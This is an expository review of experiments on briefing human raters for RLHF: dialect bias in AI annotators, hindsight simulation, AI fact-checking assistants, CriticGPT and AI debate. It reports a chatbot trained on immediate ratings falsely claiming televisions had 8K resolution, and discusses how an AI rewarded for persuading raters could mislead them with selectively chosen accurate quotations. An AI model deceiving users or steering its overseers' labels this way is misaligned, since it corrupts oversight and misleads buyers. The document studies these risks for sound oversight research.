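AI models increasingly label text in place of people, and they penalise African American English too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had no ground truth to check labels against, so he wrote each of 20 short messages in both Standard American and African American English, with identical content. Nineteen models available in early 2026 then labelled them. Eighteen rated the African American English versions as more toxic and all 19 rated them as angrier, by average margins of 9 and 15 percentage points. For 15 similarly paired self-introductions, the models called the African American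 English version professional 77 points less often. Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of AI labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal such effects. The check would be especially unhelpful if the human labels had the same slant.

Telling an AI about a text's dialect can increase its bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that AI annotators put more tweets in African American English into classes such as hate or abuse when the prompt stated the dialect. Similar information had made people more lenient. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), dialect features in the text changed AI labels more often than a phrase stating the speaker's identity did, although larger models were more robust. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing bias in RLHF too, where reward models often scored texts in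 the dialect lower and were 4% less accurate on them. If a developer asked such a model to brief human raters on dialect, the briefing could pass on the bias it was meant to remove.

### Showing raters how a decision scores

A game allows a cleaner test because the experimenters decide what counts as good play. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a red marker. Participants then chose the path they preferred from each pair of short clips. The researchers wanted to know whether they could change which quantity, partial return or regret, guided those choices.

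Partial return is the total score within the clip. Regret is how far the path falls short of the best possible play, counting what the vehicle can still earn afterwards. Suppose the marker is 10 moves away, so the best plan earns 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A, the vehicle spends three moves going the wrong way and picks up the only two coins on the map, for a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1. It is now 13 moves from the marker and can earn at most 37 more, for a total of 36, so its regret is 40 − 36 = 4. In clip B, the vehicle drives three moves straight towards the marker, for a partial return of −3 and a regret of zero. Under the σ formula that most reward models use, a rater who goes by partial return would choose A 88% of the time, and one who goes by regret would choose B 98% of the time.

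The developer has to assume which quantity the rater used to choose. If she used regret and picked B, but the algorithm treats her choice as a comparison of partial returns, training will push the estimated value of a coin below zero, because the two scores differ only in coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to form preferences the way the model assumes, rather than change the assumption. In one experiment they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. In another they taught participants to calculate one of the quantities and had them practise with feedback. In a third they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

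The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether reward functions learned from the group's preferences led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's.

| Intervention | Target | People per group | Preferences moved towards target? | Better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
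| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then rate the same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train, then rate the same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then rate a different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train, then rate a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

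Displaying the quantity worked for both targets, but it requires the true reward function, which is what RLHF is trying to learn. Training raters is feasible in practice, but the results were uneven. People trained to use partial return did so, but their labels produced worse reward functions than untrained people's labels did. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, since several reward functions can fit such labels. Calculating regret in one game and then learning another seems to have tired participants, and their preferences didn't shift. The reward function learned from their labels still improved, which is hard to explain if the training worked by changing preferences. Most groups had only 9 or 10 people, and the researchers judged the last column from performance curves rather than with a statistical test.

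Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as what it had earned. Instead, the only significant shift was towards regret.

### Where informing becomes steering

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they don't seek to change what people value, only how people turn those values into preferences. That is easy to accept within the game, since the experimenters had told everyone what each outcome was worth. But the experiment also shows that an entirely true briefing can determine the label. One group saw accurate partial returns, another saw accurate regrets, and each group's preferences moved towards the quantity it was shown. On a pair like A and B, the two groups would tend to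 give opposite labels, so a developer can influence the labels by choosing which quantity to display.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a developer might want people to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithm simpler or lets it learn from less data. Partial return is simpler to learn from than regret, but it doesn't seem to be how people naturally compare paths. In the second game, untrained participants followed the regret model more closely than participants trained in partial return followed that model. Training people in partial return therefore moved them away from their own way of comparing paths to suit the algorithm.

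Outside a game, choosing which quantity raters judge can also be a choice of values. A rater comparing two answers about back pain may favour the one that recommends a strong painkiller if asked which has the better immediate outcome, but the one that recommends exercise if asked which reflects better decision-making. Changing the question can therefore change her label without correcting a false belief. A developer could check for steering by showing her both considerations afterwards, explaining why the question favoured one of them, and asking whether she stands by her label.

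### Changing beliefs about what an AI can do

Raters also form beliefs about the AI they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer route. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car turns out to be slightly erratic, she will have taught it to take a road where a small mistake is fatal.

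Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with error-free labels, a rater who misjudges the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of one point can lower the expected return by up to ten points.

They also simulated raters on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent had a fixed chance of making a random move. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average return of 7.92 if its rater knew this and 3.47 if its rater thought half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it averaged −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought it never moved at random. But when the chance of a random move was 10%, the agent did worse with the accurate rater, averaging 1.47, than with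 a rater who thought it never moved at random, averaging 3.11.

The researchers randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After removing inattentive participants and equalising the group sizes, the researchers had 46 people in each group. They counted only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe driving, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would have the stronger preference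 for caution about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The two videos portrayed the car in incompatible ways, and raters responded to whichever one they saw. The experiment therefore shows that a briefing can change labels, but not that a true briefing changes them more than a false one. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues argue against this explanation by noting that participants who had seen the crashes showed more concern about safety in their comments on which skills the car should learn, but general nervousness could have produced the same comments.

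Dandekar and colleagues propose that showing raters demonstrations informs them if the demonstrations are representative of how the AI currently behaves. Selecting demonstrations to mislead raters, for example by hiding failures, counts as manipulation. They recommend showing raters a representative sample from the current version of the AI and repeating this as training changes it. At least one of their own videos would break this rule. The rule wouldn't determine whether to show raters partial return or regret, because both displays were accurate.

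### Telling raters what happened next

A rater who assesses advice usually has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence her guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing her the outcome before she rates the advice. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses an AI to simulate what a person would do after talking to a chatbot and what would happen as a result.

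The researchers' main test simulates a shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, but has to ask a chatbot about the products' features. A purchase that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, no purchase scores 0, and a suitable purchase scores up to 1, with a lower score if a cheaper product would have done. The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons in which another AI model played the customer. When the simulated customer rated each conversation before learning the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while the score fell below zero. One of these chatbots falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before rating, both satisfaction and the score rose.

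Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. Right after deciding whether to buy, people rated the chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same at 3.71. The average true score was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

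The drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is much better evidence of a corrected belief than the fall in "offensive" labels, because the same people rated the same conversation before and after learning a fact that the researchers knew was true. The correction was incomplete because people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, including any whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase. The researchers also collected these human ratings after training the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

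Simulated outcomes can remove the chatbot's incentive to deceive even if they are inaccurate. Liang and colleagues argue that if the simulator never sees the conversation, nothing the chatbot tells the customer can distort the simulated results of a purchase. But a misconception built into the simulator can still mislead raters. If the simulator had learned that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, it would show the rater a patient with sore hands, and she would endorse the myth more confidently than before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may also fail when consequences unfold over a long period in several stages.

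### When experts would write different briefings

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, which is more preparation than most raters can expect.

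The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Reliability on the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD. Reliability was lowest on the scale for how well a response made clear the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this scale, including 96% of those that a colleague scored as 4.

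Interviews suggested that the disagreement was about standards. The stricter psychiatrist wanted the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the AI suggested professional help and didn't present its response as therapy. The third cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help or close the chat. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would resolve this, because it might lead the psychiatrists to conform rather than judge better. They also warn that averaging the ratings produces a score none of the three would defend.

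The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so they can't represent their profession. Each rated every response only once, so the study doesn't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, but one psychiatrist gave the same score to 332 of 360 responses and was plainly applying a rule.

Suppose a developer hires one of the psychiatrists to write a briefing for lay raters. Raters briefed by the strict psychiatrist will mark down nearly every response that lacks a disclaimer, while raters briefed by the lenient one will pass most of the same responses, so the choice of author would largely determine the labels. Either briefing would make the raters agree with one another more, and a developer who measured only agreement would count both as successes. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, carers and community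 health workers may have different standards again.

The developer could try to brief raters only on facts and leave the standards to them. That would help with a plain error, such as a wrong emergency number, but facts and standards are hard to separate in this field. Even on the correctness scale, which asked whether a response conformed with clinical evidence, the psychiatrists' reliability was only 0.204.

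Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers keep the experts' ratings separate instead of averaging them. A developer could treat briefings similarly by having psychiatrists with different approaches each write one, giving each briefing to a different group of raters, and comparing the labels. The choice of psychiatrist would matter little for outputs the groups labeled the same way, but the developer would have to decide openly whose standard to train on for the rest.

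## Experiments in which an AI supplies evidence, explanations or verdicts

When an AI writes the briefings, researchers can sort the items by whether the AI was right and check how raters did on each group, without writing false briefings themselves. The fair comparison is with unbriefed raters on the same items, because questions an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### An early test of passages and explanations

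Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to mark claims as true or false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool people, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. A second also got ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third got a verdict and short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had been given the same paragraphs. A fourth got both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth got two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

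| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, accuracy rose from 59% without help to 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. People who read the explanation would have scored 78% if they had always copied ChatGPT's verdict. They took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for people who read the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Having ChatGPT argue both sides prevented this over-reliance, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

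People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Those who rejected a correct one were mostly guessing or trusting what they thought they knew. One person, relying on a memory of touring Alcatraz, accepted a false claim that the prison had a music room for well-behaved inmates, even though the explanation gave the correct answer.

### The Google DeepMind study

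In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI briefings on a task much closer to a rater's ordinary work. Raters read a user's prompt and a chatbot's full answer, then decided whether one sentence in the answer was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae.

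The researchers used the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking as ground truth. The raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and were screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The researchers did not ask them beforehand what they believed. The raters could search the web, so the study measures what a briefing adds to a rater's own research, and some of the errors it records may come from poor searching rather than false beliefs.

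The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It copied out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explained whether the quotations bore out each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

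To check a sentence that describes strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, the assistant might quote one page for the amount adults need each day (40 mg) and another for the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg), then conclude that the sentence is accurate.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting mistakes. They took the majority verdict of the remaining runs as the AI's answer, and the share of those runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

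Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a typical unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using human labels for those 280 sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The researchers then asked whether briefings from the AI could still help raters on the 280 sentences, where it was less reliable than they were.

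### What each kind of briefing did

Ten groups of raters took part, one without a briefing and nine with different parts of the assistant's output. Two of the nine saw search results, one with the selected quotations and one without. Two saw the verdict, one with the confidence score and one without. Four saw the quotations and reasoning, with the verdict, the score, both or neither. The last saw a debate. All nine were warned that the information could be misleading. The table gives the main results for the 280 uncertain sentences.

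| Briefing | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

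Search results with quotations were the only briefing that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unbriefed raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent these errors, even though the score was low for every sentence the AI got wrong.

The evidence that verdicts can mislead is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Accuracy fell when a wrong verdict came with reasoning, and a drop that large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.001). Quotations improved accuracy overall (p = 0.023), but they were the best of nine briefings. If none of the nine had any effect, there would still be a nearly one in five chance of at least one result that strong. Quotations also weren't significantly better overall than most of the fuller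 briefings.

The 64.0% is also not evidence that raters can resist bad quotations. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, and they point out that its quotations may still have been sound. The AI might have found a page that settled the question and then misread it. A rater who saw only the quotation could have read it correctly, while one who also saw the reasoning would have seen the mistake too. Leaving out the AI's conclusion would then help by removing the faulty part of the briefing.

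In the debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs, the best-scoring for "accurate" and the best-scoring for "inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the AI was right, perhaps because they couldn't see which answer it favoured. The researchers suspect that many raters ignored the debate, which was twice as long as the next longest briefing. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and neither side could reply to the other.

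None of the briefings saved time. Raters took longer per sentence with every one of them, and longest with the bare search results.

### When a briefing pays

Whether a briefing raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and how much the briefing changes raters' accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Let p be the share of items on which the AI is right, G the gain in raters' accuracy on those items, and L the loss on the others. The briefing raises overall accuracy if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L.

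With quotations, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, a gain of 8.0 points. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this 2.5-point gain was not statistically significant. The AI was right 60.5% of the time, so the overall gain was 0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5, or 5.8 points, which takes raters from 67.4% to 73.3%. One chart caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain to 4 points, but this is probably a misprint, since the text gives 67.3% throughout, in line with this calculation.

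Reasoning with a verdict gained 14.7 points where the AI was right and lost about 16.5 where it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the net gain was 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5, or 2.4 points. In general, a briefing that gains G points where the AI is right and loses L where it is wrong breaks even when the AI is right on a share L/(G + L) of items, which here is 53%. The overall gain was small because the AI was right only slightly more often than that on the sentences that were hard for it.

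The same arithmetic suggests when to show raters a verdict. If the accuracies in the table stayed fixed as the AI improved, raters would do better with reasoning and a verdict than with quotations once the AI was right on about 74% of items. But once it was right on about 76%, the developer would do better to use the AI's answer without a rater. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the corresponding figures are 70% and 73%. The exact numbers mean little, because items that are easier for the AI are usually easier for people, so raters' accuracy wouldn't stay fixed. Still, Jain and colleagues found much the same on sentences where the AI was more confident. Raters did better with some of the fuller briefings than with quotations, but the AI did better still on its own.

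### Practised and better-paid raters

By a later round, raters' unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences. The researchers attribute the rise to practice on their task and on similar ones run by other teams, though better raters may also have been more likely to return.

Quotations did not significantly help these raters. The assistant's full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The break-even rule predicts results like these, because a correct briefing adds less as raters get better at finding the answer themselves, while a wrong one can still mislead them.

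Taking a majority vote seems to have made the harm worse. When the researchers used majority labels for the 280 sentences and the AI's answers for the rest, accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full output. The drop of 1.4 points between unassisted raters and those given the full output is about 27 sentences. Since only the labels for the 280 sentences differed, accuracy on those fell by nearly 10 points, compared with 4 for individual labels. This would be expected if the briefing led many raters into the same mistake.

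Jain and colleagues also offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to raters who completed at least six sentences and got 80% right. With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, although their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. The bonus didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts that came with reasoning, so carelessness can't be the main reason they followed them. When the bonus was offered, raters given quotations were no longer significantly more accurate than those given no briefing (72.4% against 68.9%).

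### Why explanations mislead in some experiments and not in others

Passages also helped people more than explanations did in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, and about 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and faster. People who read an AI's explanation were also fast but missed more of the errors. The researchers had instructed this AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The result is therefore better evidence about one-sided advocacy than about an assistant that is free to disagree.

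Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, did not find that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong verdicts. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents it had drawn on. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People who saw no explanation accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who read an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% for those who read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

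The researchers credit the way they presented the evidence. The two documents opened with one click in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10–28% of people followed the links. The explanations also quoted particular passages, so participants could check the explanations against the documents. Some said they caught errors in the AI's logic that way.

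That can't be the whole reason, because the Google DeepMind assistant also put its quotations on the same screen and cited them in its reasoning, and raters still made mistakes by following it. The two experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw the verdict, so it measured what an explanation adds to a verdict, not whether the two together do worse than no help. The studies seem to differ even on what an explanation adds. In the DeepMind study, a wrong verdict did no significant harm alone, but did when it came with quotations and reasoning.

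The form of the answer may matter more. Warren and colleagues asked people to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. A doubtful participant could turn down a wrong verdict without knowing the right answer, whereas a DeepMind rater who chose "can't confidently assess" scored zero for that sentence. Warren and colleagues had originally asked for "true" or "false", but in the first pilot sessions people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so they changed the question to draw attention back to it. The pilot behaviour suggests that people with short, readable evidence and plenty of time may not need an explanation, though this evidence comes from only three sessions.

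Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Those who saw only an AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also read its explanation were right 72.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised the share who answered correctly from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations written by experts helped less, raising overall accuracy to 55.5%. The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, which is more often than people who saw only its answers but less often than people who also read its explanations.

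The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. But an explanation of why cracking one's knuckles is harmless depends on medical facts that most raters would have to look up. If so, explanations are better for correcting bad reasoning than for supplying missing facts, and raters who lack facts need evidence they can read for themselves.

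### Honest mistakes

Most of the assistants in these experiments were built to find the right answer, and their mistakes left signs that people could use. People in several of the studies caught errors by noticing that an explanation contradicted itself or that a quotation didn't support the conclusion. The Google DeepMind team used disagreement between repeated runs to decide which sentences to send to raters. An AI rewarded in training for winning raters over might leave fewer signs, so its wrong briefings could do more damage than these experiments suggest.

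Such an AI could also mislead raters with accurate quotations. The DeepMind team's software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but not that it was representative. An assistant could influence the rater's label without making a false statement by quoting the one website that blames arthritis on knuckle-cracking and leaving out every study that found no link. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence selected in this way could be highly persuasive, particularly when the documents are long. Their participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics, although the researchers had concealed where the documents came from. An AI could reveal less of its own opinion by suggesting questions for the rater to research. Researchers have also tested the danger of misleading raters directly, in experiments with deliberately deceptive explanations.

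### AI critiques of code

OpenAI tried a different kind of briefing, a list of the faults in an answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe each one, and then rank several critiques of the altered code. Contractors could easily tell whether a critique had found a bug they had inserted themselves. Contractors also agreed more about the quality of critiques when they had a description of a known bug. That description was itself a briefing, though agreement alone doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate.

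To test CriticGPT as an assistant, the researchers put its critique in the contractor's answer box, where the contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment. Contractors with this help found more of the serious problems than contractors working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs, but fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. A second contractor preferred the assisted critique to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time. The paper also reports that contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, but OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the 63% as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

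The test closest to ordinary rating used ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critiques look more effective than they were, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was also no ground truth, so critiques may have persuaded some contractors to mark down good answers. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about imaginary errors. McAleese and colleagues add that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels, and that they hadn't tested whether training on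 assisted ratings produces better models.

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was starting to use such critics in its RLHF labelling. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025) that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe a successor that can read a whole codebase and run the code, and that reviews every code change engineers propose at OpenAI. Its users are programmers rather than raters, but its designers use a rule much like the break-even rule to decide whether a comment is worth showing. The chance that the comment is correct, times what it would save, must exceed the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm would do.

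The simpler rule leaves out the time spent checking, which matters for raters too. A briefing that takes ten minutes to verify may not be worth giving even if it never lowers accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because they expected programmers to stop using a tool that wasted their time. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, a measure of how often they accept its advice rather than of its accuracy. The team's main worry about over-reliance is that programmers may take a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A rater could make the same mistake with a critique that lists no errors.

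## Experiments with debate between AIs

Researchers first tested debate with people standing in for the AIs. These early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. A judge who hasn't read the story properly has to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one after seeing a case for each. Few people already have a view about the plot of an obscure story, so these experiments test whether debate can supply a missing fact, and we can learn little from them about false beliefs.

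### Judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds per question to skim the story and choose an answer. On the largest set of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw both writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. In the two smaller sets, adding the arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 4.6 points.

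One possible explanation was that the arguments didn't respond to each other. The same team's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. It used 16 judges picked for their skill, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. When the incentive to abstain was weak, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly with the story and quotations alone. With the arguments and rebuttals as well, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

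### Judges who depended on the debaters

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result on the same kind of question. The study recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. This time the judges couldn't open the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which software marked as genuine. After each round a judge could ask questions, then either decide or accept a small penalty to hear more.

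When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). In a consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and it often repeated quotations the judge had already seen.

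Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit but Parrish and colleagues didn't. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had no story to skim, so they had more to learn from the debaters. They could also ask questions. The debaters never knew which round would be the last, so an opponent might still reply to any lie.

Later evidence favours the explanation that judges had no story to skim. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but fixed every debate at three rounds. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which drafted each argument 16 times and submitted the draft that another AI model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Their accuracy was the same whether or not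 they could question the debaters.

The two earlier teams also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with the quotations alone, whereas Michael and colleagues compared it with an adviser who was often lying. None of the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment read the quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested that condition, but only with an AI judge, which was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments that lacked verified quotations, since a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a plot to support it. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

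These results would all make sense if judges learn mostly from the evidence and the argument around it adds little. Debate could still be useful for collecting the evidence, because each side has a reason to quote what the other would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in just over half of the human consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs.

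### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person who lacks the facts assesses the output of a single system that may be misleading. RLHF might accidentally teach an AI to mislead raters, while in consultancy the researchers order it to. Making the adviser wrong exactly half the time also allows a fair comparison with debate, because a judge who learns nothing will score about 50% in either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

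The resemblance is only partial. A judge learns nothing from the verdict of an adviser who is wrong half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more often than that. Beating such an adviser is an easy test for a developer who could instead give raters no briefing, evidence alone, or an adviser that argues for the answer it believes.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also mixes two possible benefits, hearing both sides and having the sides attack each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with a "double consultancy", in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. When each side speaks only once, the judge sees the same format as in a debate, yet models trained to win debates still led AI judges to more accurate verdicts than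 models trained as consultants did. This suggests that practice against an opponent improves what a model writes even when no opponent replies.

### Judges chosen for their beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, addressed the problem of mistaken raters more directly by selecting judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

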